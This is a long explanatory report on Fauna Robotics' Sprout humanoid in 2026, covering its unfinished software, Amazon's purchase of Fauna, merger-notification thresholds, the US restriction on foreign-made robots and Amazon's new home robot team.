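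Fauna also launched Sprout without a finished conversational agent. Its software diagram includes a reasoning engine, a memory and a component for social context, but Fauna notes that these are illustrations and not part of the initial SDK. Cochran presented the gaps as an opportunity and called Sprout "a canvas" for manipulation, task planning and voice interfaces.

Filling those gaps takes more than a chatbot and a microphone. *CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot assistant that breaks a request into smaller tasks and sets a test for whether each is complete. A separate program checks those tests using what the robot sees. The assistant saves lasting facts about people, such as their habits and possessions, but not passing wishes. Because several people share the robot, it also has rules for working out whom a fact is about. Confusing one child's allergy with another's, for example, could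 be dangerous.

A Sprout customer would have to write or adapt all of this. A university laboratory could reasonably do that work, and may even want to do it as research, but it would be a lot to ask of a hotel.

Oitzman quotes Cochran as saying that Sprout offered "voice interaction" out of the box. This is true of listening and speaking, but the phrase could easily mislead a buyer who expected to converse with the robot. The confusion persisted in November 2026, when Newsroom America repeated a newsletter's description of Sprout as able to "hold conversations".

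### Software updates and outside research in 2026

Fauna had planned to add new abilities through software updates, but there is no sign that it announced one between the launch and early December 2026. In June, Fauna's product page still offered the Creator Edition and listed no software version. In November, the company's news page listed only Cochran's launch essay. This is weak evidence, because the page also omitted the press release issued the same day as the essay, and Fauna may have sent updates to customers privately.

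No outside group appears to have published experiments with Sprout by early December either. NYU Tandon's announcement of its work with the robot contained no results. Ten months is a short time to receive a new robot, learn its software, run a study and write it up, so the lack of published experiments is weak evidence about Sprout's quality. But nearly all the technical claims about the robot still come from its maker. A search for such research may turn up a different robot with the same name. *SPROUT* (Alvarez Valdivia, McFarland and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft machine that grows like a vine to explore collapsed buildings.

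Researchers who tested humanoids in 2026 often used Chinese ones. *FADA* (2026) tests a way of adapting policies trained in simulation to real robots, using Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1. Its main hardware test has five tasks. For walking, the researchers measured how far the robot's speed differed from the commanded speed. For copied movements lasting about 15 seconds, they measured the error at each joint and counted any fall as a failure. Fauna could have run similar tests on Sprout, which would have let customers compare it with the G1.

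*RoboColosseum* (2026) tests robots outside the laboratory, in places such as homes, dormitories, food courts and factories. Up to 30 full-time operators run the trials, reset the objects and judge the results. The project covers four types of robot so that researchers can check whether a finding holds on different hardware. The G1 is the only humanoid among them, although homes and food courts are much closer to the places Fauna designed Sprout for.

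## The sale to Amazon, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, exactly eight weeks after Sprout went on sale, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had bought Fauna Robotics. The deal had closed the week before, according to anonymous sources who knew about it. Amazon confirmed the purchase that day, and Cochran announced it on Fauna's website.

### What Amazon and Fauna confirmed

Much of the later coverage relied on Bloomberg's story, which the trade newspaper Transport Topics carried at length as *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids*. Some of the story's details came from Amazon, some came from unnamed people, and some have no stated source.

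| Detail | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Fauna's founders and employees join Amazon in New York | Amazon |
| Fauna keeps selling Sprout and looking for new customers | Amazon and Fauna |
| Fauna keeps its name, as "Fauna Robotics, an Amazon company" | Fauna |
| The deal closed in the week of 16 March | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg |
| Fauna is moving to an Amazon building in the New York area | Bloomberg, no source given |
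| The Personal Robotics Group is part of Amazon's operations division | Bloomberg, no source given |
| Amazon does not plan to use Sprout in its operations and has not decided how to market the technology to consumers | Bloomberg, no source given |

The operations division runs Amazon's warehouses and deliveries, so it was a surprising place for a group that develops home robots. Amazon's home robot Astro had come from the devices business. Amazon may have put the group in operations because it already had many robot engineers there.

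Amazon told Wessling it was taking a "well thought-out and measured approach" to finding out what personal robots could do. Its spokesperson also praised Fauna's "vision to build capable, safe, and fun robots for everyone", which repeats Fauna's mission almost word for word. The spokesperson added that Amazon had robotics expertise and decades of experience in people's homes through its shopping and devices businesses. In November, Amazon gave a slightly different reason, saying it was "committed to tackling the challenges that can unlock the personal robotics category". Newsroom America took that quotation from a newsletter.

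None of these statements commits Amazon to a product, a price or a date. That caution is understandable after Astro, which Amazon announced with a retail price but never put on general sale. It also means that confident accounts of Amazon's plans are guesses. For example, Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) claims that Amazon bought Fauna to support its own humanoid programme, a reason Amazon did not give in March.

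Cochran's announcement was mostly for customers. Fauna Robotics (2026) promised to support everyone who already had a Sprout and said there would be "no change to the work we are doing together today". The company was also hiring.

### Rivr, the other robot company Amazon bought that month

Amazon also bought Rivr, a Zurich company that makes a four-legged robot with wheels for carrying parcels to people's doors. It completed the purchase in the week of 16 March, according to a CNBC report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires last-mile delivery robot startup Rivr* (2026). If the unnamed sources were right about when the Fauna deal closed, the two deals closed within days of each other.

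The current model, Rivr Two, can carry more than 27 kg, which is more than Sprout weighs, and travels at up to 14 km/h. It can climb stairs, open gates and stop at red lights. Amazon reportedly wants to put the robots in delivery vans so that driver and robot can take parcels to different doors at the same stop. It told the contractors who run its deliveries that the work was at an early stage and that it would ask them to help with field tests.

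Amazon had earlier tested a six-wheeled delivery robot, Scout, in several parts of the United States, but it ended the programme in 2022 because Scout did not meet customers' expectations (Wessling, 2026, *Amazon acquires robotic doorstep delivery provider RIVR*).

The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026) treats the purchases of Fauna and Rivr as parts of one plan to put robots in the warehouse, on the delivery route and eventually in the home. This is the outlet's inference. Amazon said it bought Rivr for research, delivery workers' safety and better deliveries.

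Amazon also had earlier ties to Rivr. The company grew out of a robotics laboratory at ETH Zurich in 2023, and Bezos Expeditions, the family office of Amazon's founder, led its $22 million seed round the next year, according to Nugent (2026), in *Amazon buys ETH robotics spinout Rivr*. An Amazon investment fund also took part. Neither Amazon nor Bezos was among Fauna's publicly named investors.

Paolo Pirjanian, whose company made the social robot Moxie, became Amazon's vice president of last-mile delivery automation in October 2025. He knew well what can go wrong when a company sells a talking robot to families, but there is no public evidence that he had a part in buying Fauna.

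Rivr's engineers could help Fauna's, because Sprout walks without using its camera to place its feet and Rivr's robot already climbs stairs. Rivr once adapted its software to a new type of robot in a week. But a four-legged robot is much harder to tip over than Sprout, so Fauna could probably reuse Rivr's training methods more easily than the finished policies. Amazon has not announced any joint work by the two teams.

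### Two other purchases of humanoid companies

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, bought the humanoid maker Mentee Robotics shortly before Amazon bought Fauna. Mobileye (2026) reported that the deal closed in early February and reduced its cash by $591 million, net of the cash Mentee held. Mobileye had agreed to pay $900 million, about two-thirds in cash and the rest in shares. It aimed for series production of Mentee's robots in 2028.

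Mentee was four years old and had no reported revenue, so the price shows how much a buyer might pay for a humanoid company with almost no sales. It is a poor guide to what Amazon paid for Fauna, though, because Mentee and its buyer were connected. Amnon Shashua had founded both companies and was Mobileye's chief executive and Mentee's chairman, according to CTech's *Mobileye acquires Shashua's robotics startup for $900 million*. He recused himself, and the board of Intel, Mobileye's majority owner, approved the purchase, but a deal between two companies with the same founder is still weaker evidence of market value than a sale to an unrelated buyer.

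Meta's purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence is closer to the Fauna deal in some ways. It closed on 1 May 2026, and Meta did not disclose the price either, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026). The start-up developed AI models for robots. Co-founder Xiaolong Wang said it had about 20 employees, according to index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*. Its other founder, Lerrel Pinto, had also helped to start Fauna, which he left in 2025. Amazon and Meta bought the two companies within six weeks of each other.

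Meta wanted to supply humanoid technology to other manufacturers, much as Google supplies Android to phone makers. SiliconANGLE speculates that people might one day control a humanoid's arms with Meta's wristband, which grew out of work at CTRL-labs, where Cochran and Merel met.

### Why Amazon might have wanted Fauna

Amazon may have bought Fauna to get a home robot sooner. Fauna had spent about two years developing a humanoid that could walk, and Amazon could have needed as long to build its own. Amazon's references to customers' homes fit this explanation, as do the job advertisements for a household robot that International Business Times reported in November. The advertisements show that Amazon wanted to build such a robot, but not that it would be based on Sprout.

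heise online's *Humanoid robot Sprout for research* suggests two versions of this plan. Amazon could turn Sprout itself into a product for everyone, or it could use what it learned from Sprout to design a different robot. A different robot seems more likely. Sprout costs about thirty times as much as Astro did, and Fauna launched it without any ability to handle objects by itself. A cheaper Sprout with a safety certificate for use in homes would be good evidence that Amazon had chosen to sell it to families after all.

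Hiring Fauna's staff may have been just as important. Few groups of 50 people have designed a walking humanoid, put it on sale and delivered it to customers. Fushman, whose firm had invested in Fauna and so had an interest in praising it, stressed that its staff came from DeepMind, Meta and Harvard. Some had previously worked at Amazon, according to The Next Web. Meta's purchase of a 20-person start-up with no robot on sale also supports the idea that large companies were paying for people.

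Amazon kept Sprout on sale, whereas companies that buy a start-up only for its staff often shut down the product. This is only weak evidence that Amazon had motives besides hiring, because supporting a small number of robots costs it very little. It would be much more likely that Amazon only wanted the staff if it stopped selling Sprout and moved Fauna's engineers to unrelated projects.

Amazon may also have wanted to learn from Sprout's users. It told Wessling that it was "eager to learn from the creator community as they use Sprout". According to Sacra, more robots in laboratories could produce more applications, feedback and recordings of people operating the robot, which would make Sprout attractive to more buyers.

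Amazon can learn from support requests which parts break and what people try to make the robot do, without seeing any of a customer's data, but it would need recordings to train a policy. In a hypothetical example, 200 laboratories that each recorded an hour of teleoperation on 250 days a year would produce 50,000 hours annually. Fauna has not published how many robots it has sold, and neither company has announced that customers' recordings go to Amazon. Amazon could also hire operators to make recordings with its own Sprouts, choosing the tasks it cared about. If it offered discounts to customers who shared recordings, that would suggest it valued outside data more than recordings it could make itself.

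Amazon most likely bought Fauna to hire a team that already had a working robot, so that it could develop one for the home sooner. Data from Sprout's users was probably a useful extra. Income from Sprout can't have mattered much, since even 1,000 sales would bring in only $50 million, and Amazon's annual sales are more than $600 billion.

The price would help show whether Amazon wanted only Fauna's staff or the robot's design as well. A price of $30 million, roughly what investors had put in, would be $600,000 per employee, which a large company might well spend on recruitment alone. At $300 million, or $6 million per employee, Amazon would probably have expected to use the design too. Even the higher price would not be conclusive, because technology companies have paid some AI researchers far more than $6 million.

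### Why there was no merger fight

Regulators had spent almost eighteen months reviewing Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot. The Fauna deal became public only after it had closed, and no competition authority announced an investigation. The deal's size may be part of the reason.

In the United States, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the minimum deal value at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. If Amazon paid that much or less for Fauna, it did not have to notify either agency.

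Even at a higher price, the deal might not have required a notification. Deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million require one only if one company has assets or annual sales of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million, according to Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026*. Amazon is far above the higher figure. Fauna would have had to sell 536 Sprouts in a year to reach $26.8 million in sales, and it had only started selling them in January.

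Fauna's assets are harder to estimate. It had raised perhaps $30 million but had spent two years paying engineers and building robots, so it may well have had less than $26.8 million left. In that case Amazon could have paid several hundred million dollars without notifying the agencies, because the exemption for small companies covers deals of up to $535.5 million (Ciani-Dausch, Schwartz and Belin, 2026, *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees*).

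Prices of similar companies do not show whether the sale required notification. Investors had last valued Rivr at $100 million, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon acquires Rivr, maker of a stair-climbing delivery robot*. That is below the minimum for notification, while Mobileye's $900 million price for Mentee is far above the point where the exemption ends. The agencies keep notifications confidential, so the lack of news about one is not evidence that there was none.

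Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2016* notes that American agencies can also investigate a merger too small to require notification. They would have had a weak case against this one, because Amazon did not sell a humanoid and the purchase therefore did not reduce the number of humanoids on the market. Laboratories that disliked the new owner could still buy a robot from another company.

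In the iRobot case, the European Commission was concerned that Amazon would use its online marketplace against rivals. That concern would not have easily applied to Fauna, which sold an expensive research robot to laboratories and companies, not household shoppers. Fauna was also much too small for an ordinary European review, which requires at least two of the companies involved to have EU sales of more than €100 million each, even under the lower of the two tests.

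A regulator could have argued that the deal removed a future competitor, because Fauna and Amazon might each have sold a home humanoid. Such cases are hard to prove when neither product exists and several better-funded companies are developing one. If Amazon does start selling a home humanoid, the concern about its marketplace will return, since rival makers will probably want to sell theirs on Amazon too. Because the Fauna purchase is complete, regulators would have to address that concern by policing Amazon's conduct.

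### Building on a robot that Amazon owns

The sale created a problem for some of the customers Fauna was trying to attract. A developer platform depends on outside companies building on it, and Sacra argues that they may hesitate when its owner competes with them in retail, delivery or home devices. A retailer testing Sprout as a shop assistant, for example, might not want Amazon to learn what worked.

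Among Fauna's first customers, Boston Dynamics and Disney had more reason to worry about the sale than NYU and the University of California, San Diego. Boston Dynamics sells warehouse robots, which Amazon also develops, and Disney competes with Amazon in video streaming. Academic researchers usually want to publish their results anyway, though they might still ask who can see recordings of the people in their experiments.

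Amazon answered that Fauna would "continue to seek new business as they do today". This addresses whether outsiders can still buy a Sprout, but not what Amazon might learn from them. In the same statement, Amazon said it was eager to learn from people who use the robot, which a university may welcome but a competitor may not.

Amazon has closed a robot platform to outsiders before. In 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, which made shelf-carrying warehouse robots, for $775 million. Other retailers also used Kiva's robots, but Amazon stopped selling them to other companies. It had a strong reason to do so because the robots made its warehouses more efficient and it could deny rivals the same advantage. Amazon has less to gain from withholding Sprout while it has no home robot business to protect, but that could change if it launches a product.

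Customers can partly protect themselves by running their programs and processing speech locally. A contract could also bar Fauna from passing their recordings to other parts of Amazon and guarantee spare parts and support for several years. Fauna's public promise was much less specific, and Amazon had already shut down its Astro for Business robots within a year of their launch.

There is no public evidence that any customer left Fauna because of the sale. Researchers who have already written software for Sprout would find it hard to switch to another robot, so they may well stay whatever they think of Amazon. Orders from companies choosing their first humanoid would be a better measure of whether Amazon's ownership puts buyers off, but Fauna does not publish them.

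## Competing robots and the US restriction on foreign-made models, 2026

In late 2026, a company could buy a humanoid robot for much less than the $50,000 Fauna charged for Sprout. Most of the cheaper models came from China, which had about 85% of the world market, according to an Associated Press report, *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026). In July, the US government banned most new foreign-made models from the US market but allowed existing ones to stay on sale.

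### The alternatives to Sprout

Most of the sizes and prices below are what each maker gave when it announced or launched its robot, so current prices may differ.

| Robot and maker | Height | Weight | Price | Intended buyer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprout, Fauna (US) | 107 cm | 22.7 kg | $50,000 | Laboratories and companies that write their own applications | On sale since January 2026 |
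| G1, Unitree (China) | 132 cm | 35 kg | From $16,000 | Researchers and developers | On sale, including in the US |
| R1, Unitree (China) | 121 cm | 25 kg | From $5,900 | Developers and hobbyists | On sale, including in the US |
| T1, Booster (China) | 118 cm | 30 kg | Depends on version and dealer | Universities and robot football teams | On sale |
| NEO, 1X (US and Norway) | 168 cm | 30 kg | $20,000, or $499 a month | Households | Announced: orders opened in October 2025, with deliveries promised for 2026 |
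| Figure 03, Figure (US) | About 170 cm | About 60 kg | None announced | Businesses and, later, households | Announced in October 2025 with no date for public sales |
| Optimus, Tesla (US) | 173 cm | 57 kg | $20,000 to $30,000 (long-term target) | Tesla's own factories first | Announced in 2021; in January 2026 Tesla hoped to start public sales by the end of 2027 |

Unitree's starting prices are for basic versions, which give owners limited access to the software. Researchers usually need the education versions, and a fully equipped one can cost about as much as Sprout.

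Sprout's small size gives it only a modest safety advantage over the R1. If each robot's centre of mass is at half its height, an R1 releases about 148 joules when it falls, compared with Sprout's 119. The G1 releases about 227 joules, and Figure 03 and Optimus release roughly 500 each. A laboratory that only wants a light humanoid could buy a basic R1 for less than an eighth of Sprout's price. Sprout's soft covers, expressive face and yielding movements are better reasons than its size to pay more, especially for research with children.

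### What home humanoids could do

NEO is the only robot in the table that its maker offered to households from the start. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, and a person remotely operated it for every task she saw. It took just over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned for NEO to do some simple jobs by itself. Owners could book a remote operator for harder jobs, and those sessions would also provide training data.

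Figure has shown more autonomy. In January 2026 it released a video of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes, a sequence of 61 actions. Figure said that nobody intervened. The video is good evidence that the robot can do the job, but Figure chose the kitchen and the recording, and one successful run doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

Long tasks need very reliable steps. If a robot completes each of 61 actions 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes the whole task only about 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). At 99.9% per action, it finishes about 94% of the time. A robot that notices a dropped plate and picks it up can do much better, so the ability to recover may matter as much as dexterity.

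Both demonstrations are old for a fast-moving field, and a robot with another year of training may well be faster and need less help. A household would learn more from tests in homes the robot had never seen, if the results included the time taken and the share of attempts that needed an operator. Fauna launched Sprout without the ability to handle objects autonomously, so Fauna started behind both companies on chores.

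### Which robots the American rule covers

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made robots to the Covered List, its list of security risks, a day after a group of agencies convened by the White House sent it a formal finding about them (FCC, 2026). The FCC regulates equipment that emits radio energy, which includes almost all modern electronics, but it needed the finding because it cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative.

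The notice uses the agencies' definition of an "advanced robotic device", which the law firm Cooley (2026) sets out. The device must be mobile and meet four conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, by following commands, responding to its sensors, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station.
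- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

Sprout meets all four criteria. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes FCC guidance confirming that many robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers do too. A new wheeled home robot like Astro would also meet them. The definition leaves out drones and connected cars, which the government already restricts under other rules, as well as underwater vehicles, medical devices and robot arms fixed in one place.

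### When a robot counts as foreign

A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in a US factory and American components make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The test is the same whatever the nationality of the robot's maker. The agencies borrowed it from the "Buy American" rules for government purchasing, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains.

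A robot assembled in Ohio from $10,000 of components, $7,000 of them American, passes until the end of 2028 but fails from 2029. With only $6,000 of American components, it would count as "foreign-produced" even before 2029. Parts from allied countries count as foreign. A Chinese company could pass by building robots in the United States with enough American parts, while an American company that assembles its robots in Mexico would fail.

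Law firms differ on whether the cost test applies to every robot. Morrison Foerster notes that the purchasing rules waive it for commercially available off-the-shelf products, which would leave only the requirement for a US factory. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's guidance, describes the 65% threshold as a condition that every domestic robot must meet. Even if the waiver applies, it may not help a new model much, because the purchasing rules define an off-the-shelf product as one that already sells in substantial quantities, and a new model cannot go on sale in the United States until the FCC authorises it.

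### Why older models stay on sale

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Applicants must now certify that their product is not on the Covered List. A robot on the list cannot get a new authorisation, but the listing does not cancel an existing one. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep importing and selling previously authorised models, and owners can keep using them. The listing does not restrict federal government purchases either.

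Whether a foreign-made robot is exempt depends on when its model was authorised rather than when the robot was made. Sidley warns that a robot already in a warehouse on 28 July is not exempt if its model had no authorisation by then.

Updating an older model is harder than selling it, because FCC rules have barred the usual simplified approval of minor changes for anything on the Covered List since December 2025. Without an exception, a robot's maker could not even have fixed a security flaw. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) provided that exception on the day of the listing. Until at least 1 January 2029, it lets already authorised robots receive software updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security fixes and updates that keep the robot working.

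The exception does not cover new hardware. Makers may be able to get a separate waiver for a replacement part, but Cooley says the change should not improve the robot's performance, turn it into a distinct model or replace an American part with a foreign one. The waiver would therefore suit a company whose supplier has stopped making a chip, but not one that wants to give an old robot better hands.

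### Exemptions and later changes

A maker can also ask the Department of War (the US Defense Department) for a Conditional Approval, which exempts a particular foreign-made robot or class of robots. Applicants have to disclose their ownership, list every component with its country of origin, and commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. According to Sidley, the plan must give figures for hiring, investment and additional factory space, and the company must then report progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

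Morrison Foerster thinks that a company whose supply chain depends heavily on China is very unlikely to succeed, even with a generous plan. Under the similar restrictions on drones and routers, most approvals have gone to companies based in the United States or allied countries. The rule is likely to favor companies from those countries too, although its wording is neutral.

The first exemption for robots came six weeks after the listing. In September the FCC (2026) announced that the Department of War had approved four models from Husqvarna, a Swedish company best known for garden machinery. The approval has no stated end date, unlike the approvals for routers.

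In October the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots, so Intel was probably the recipient. Permanent rules on changes to older models were still pending.

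Another restriction took effect on 13 October. It can bar a new device, wherever it is made, if it contains processors or similar components from companies named on the Covered List, such as Huawei. A robot built in the United States from mostly American parts could therefore be barred because of one chip.

### The security case

The agencies gave two main reasons for listing foreign-made robots. Attackers or foreign governments could take control of networked robots or use them to spy on people, and the United States would be vulnerable if it depended on foreign factories for robots.

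The first reason rests partly on real incidents, which K&L Gates summarises. An April 2025 report described a possible built-in backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs that gave outsiders access to their cameras and full control of their movements. In September 2025, researchers published a way to take over Unitree robots. A hijacked robot could look for others nearby, so an attack might spread between them. In early 2026, a security flaw exposed live camera pictures, microphone audio and maps of owners' homes from thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

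These incidents matter more for a home humanoid than for most devices, because it has cameras, can walk into any room and may be strong enough to hurt someone. They are good evidence that robots need better security, but weaker evidence for restricting robots by where they are made, since careless programmers in New York and Hangzhou can leave the same flaws in a robot.

The rule also allows existing Unitree robots to stay on sale, although one of the incidents involved the company's machines. FindLaw, a legal information site, cites the technology reporter Sean Hollister's observation that the application for a Conditional Approval focuses on ownership and the origin of parts and has no questions about a product's security measures. Hollister suggests the government may also want to push manufacturers to move to the United States.

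A robot's maker can change its software after it has been tested, and a government that can put pressure on the maker could demand a malicious update. Ownership may therefore matter as much as the code. Unitree, for example, is on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, according to TechSpot's *The US just banned Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters* (2026). A supporter of the rule could cite this risk, but it is a reason to restrict particular owners, as the FCC did with Huawei, rather than every robot made outside the United States.

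The second reason fits the rule better. If one country makes most of the world's humanoids, a trade dispute could cut off supplies, and requiring American factories and parts directly reduces that risk. But American buyers have fewer robots to choose from while companies build those factories.

Some American robot makers wanted the restriction. Standard Bots told The Robot Report that it had argued for such a measure at the White House and in testimony to Congress. The company had just raised $200 million to expand its US manufacturing, so it had a commercial interest in the restriction as well as a security argument for it.

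### Unitree's reply

Unitree was about to sell shares on the Shanghai stock exchange when the FCC acted, and it had to explain the risk to investors. In its updated prospectus, the company said that its main models, including the G1, R1 and larger H2 humanoids, already had American authorisation and could stay on sale. It warned that future models might not be authorised and that the FCC could later withdraw existing authorisations, according to *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

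The United States provided 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, down from 19.5% in the previous one. Losing all of that revenue would hurt the company but probably not threaten it. The rule does not stop current sales, so the damage would come gradually, as the models Unitree can sell in America become outdated.

Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute, told Ma that the restriction affected Unitree's market access but not its technology. He argued that it could raise costs and slow robotics research in the United States. China's commerce ministry called the measure discriminatory, demanded its withdrawal and threatened countermeasures.

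### The effect on American laboratories

Liu's warning about research is plausible because many American laboratories use Unitree robots. These laboratories can still buy the G1 and R1, and results from those models will remain comparable with earlier work. They will have difficulty when Unitree releases a better robot that laboratories in Europe and Asia can order but they cannot easily get.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* calls such concerns unfounded. FCC rules let a company or research institution import up to 4,000 units of each unauthorised model for testing, evaluation or product development. Each new generation counts as a separate model, so a laboratory could import Unitree's next humanoid to train policies on it or take it apart.

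This is a good answer for now, but the think tank that gives it also considers the 4,000-unit limit far too generous. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40 units. Forty robots would still be enough for most laboratories.

The permitted purposes could matter more than the number of robots allowed. Training a new walking policy on an imported robot seems to count as testing or development, but using ten robots to teach undergraduates or to study how children respond to them fits less clearly. The exception also does not cover robots for resale, so a university might have to import the robots itself instead of ordering from an American dealer. A large engineering department could do that, but a schoolteacher or a small company probably could not.

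### What the rule means for Sprout

Fauna was building Sprout in New York City at launch, so the robot probably meets the requirement for a US factory. It is unclear whether Sprout meets the requirement for parts, because Fauna's engineers describe a flexible global supply chain and the company has not disclosed which motors it uses.

Motors and the NVIDIA computer are probably among Sprout's most expensive components. The computer's main processor is made in Asia, and its American design does not count towards the 65%. The motors could decide whether Sprout reaches 65%, because the purchasing rules generally count a component made in the United States as American even if it contains foreign materials. A motor unit that Fauna or an American supplier built from imported magnets and bearings could therefore count in full, while the same unit bought complete from China would not count.

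If Sprout passes the test, the rule does not restrict it. Fauna could keep buying some foreign parts, since the listing applies to whole robots and not to motors or batteries sold separately. But a Sprout with 70% American parts would stop qualifying in 2029.

If Sprout fails the test, Fauna can still sell the current model, provided the company obtained authorisation before 28 July. It probably did, because it had been selling the robot since January and American law generally requires authorisation before sale. Security fixes could continue until at least 2029. It is less clear whether the exception would cover the updates Fauna had planned, such as teaching Sprout to pick things up by itself, since they would add abilities rather than keep the robot safe or working.

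New hardware would be the bigger problem. Cameras on Sprout's wrists or a sixth joint in each leg would improve its performance, so Fauna could not expect a waiver for them. A cheaper home version would be a new model and would need a Conditional Approval or more American parts. The parts rule could make it harder to keep the price low, because cheap motors and batteries often come from China.

Amazon is better placed than an independent start-up to deal with the restriction. It can afford to move production or commit to an American factory, and its subsidiary Eero, which makes home routers, has already been through a similar process. Eero received a Conditional Approval on 22 April 2026, only 30 days after the FCC listed foreign-made routers. The approval also covers routers for Leo, Amazon's satellite internet service. Approval for routers doesn't guarantee approval for a robot, but Amazon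 already knows what the government wants to see in an application.

The rule could also reduce Sprout's competition, though not quickly. Sprout's advantage should grow if Unitree's next robots stay off the American market and the FCC cuts the research allowance. Even then, Fauna would have to compete with other American makers, and a laboratory with a $10,000 budget could not afford a Sprout.

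## Amazon's home robot team and the data such a robot collects, March to December 2026

Amazon said little about its Personal Robotics Group for more than seven months after it confirmed the purchase of Fauna. The broadcaster CNBC published the first detailed account on 8 November 2026, after reviewing Amazon's job advertisements and employee profiles. Other outlets' reports that month mostly repeated CNBC's findings, so they add little evidence.

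### Who is on the team

Amazon was recruiting for a "new-to-world robot product", according to International Business Times. One job advertisement was for a robot that could get around a changing home by itself, and another sought people to make robots that are useful and enjoyable to interact with. The team had already been working for several months, according to *Amazon veut remettre un robot dans votre salon* (Olivier, 2026).

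Newsroom America, citing a newsletter, reported that the group combines Fauna's staff with people from Lab126, the Amazon laboratory that developed the Kindle e-reader and the Echo speaker. Earlier in 2026, Amazon also moved much of the Astro team onto the project. Qureshi (2026), in *Amazon Assembles a New Home Robot Team After Astro*, calls the transferred staff "key personnel", which could mean far fewer people, and neither report gives a number.

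Combining the teams makes sense. Fauna's engineers know how to make a small robot walk and yield, but they had sold Sprout for only two months when Amazon bought the company. Lab126 has designed devices that Amazon sells by the million, and the Astro team has seen how a robot fails in ordinary homes. The transfers may be bad for Astro's owners, some of whom already worry about the robot's future, because a smaller Astro team would probably add fewer features.

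### Luca Carlone and spatial perception

Amazon also brought in Luca Carlone, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the same newsletter. MIT lists him as an associate professor and an "Amazon Scholar". Amazon Scholars work on the company's projects while keeping their university posts, so Carlone is probably still at MIT. His MIT page doesn't mention the Personal Robotics Group, and only press reports connect him with the home robot.

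Carlone's ties to Amazon are older than the team. The company gave him a research award in 2019 for mapping by several robots over long periods and another in 2021 for "real-time spatial AI", according to Amazon Science's *Luca Carlone*.

Carlone works on spatial perception, a robot's ability to understand what is around it and where. MIT News describes perception as a key gap between humans and robots. Sprout's maps, for example, record where surfaces are but not what they belong to, so a customer has to tell Sprout which part of the map is the kitchen.

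Metric-semantic mapping, the subject of Carlone's 2019 award, adds meanings to the shapes. A typical system works like this:

1. The robot builds a three-dimensional map from its sensors.
2. A neural network finds objects in the camera images and labels them.
3. The software transfers the labels to the map, so that "refrigerator" has a position and a size.
4. It groups the objects into rooms. A room with a refrigerator, a cooker and a sink is probably a kitchen.

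A robot with such a map could find the kitchen without anyone labelling the home for it. MIT titled a 2020 article about this research "Alexa, go to the kitchen and fetch me a snack".

Labels also help when a home changes. If somebody moves a chair, a purely geometric map loses one obstacle and gains another. A robot that recognises the same chair in both places can update the chair's position without changing the rest of the map.

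A home contains thousands of objects, and a robot cannot usefully keep track of them all. MIT's Luca Carlone describes Clio, a method from his laboratory that quickly maps a scene and identifies the items needed for a given set of tasks. A robot that has to move a bookcase can treat the bookcase and its contents as one object, but to fetch an atlas it needs to distinguish the individual books.

Carlone's group has also worked on building detailed maps from ordinary colour images. This might let Amazon make the robot cheaper by leaving out a depth camera, although Amazon has not announced which sensors it will use. Better perception would not solve object handling, since a robot can locate a mug precisely and still drop it.

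### What the job advertisements leave open

The advertisements suggest that Amazon wants a robot that moves around a home without a person steering it. Qureshi reports that they also mention "fleet infrastructure", which usually means software for monitoring, updating and repairing many robots at once. If 1,000 robots each needed human help once a day, Amazon would handle about 42 requests an hour. But test robots need such software too, so the phrase is weak evidence that a launch is close.

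Amazon has not disclosed the robot's shape, tasks, price or release date. The phrase "new-to-world" suggests something other than an improved Astro, but it could describe a humanoid, a wheeled robot with arms or a small companion with neither. Olivier suggests that Amazon might want to sell a companion, a domestic assistant or both.

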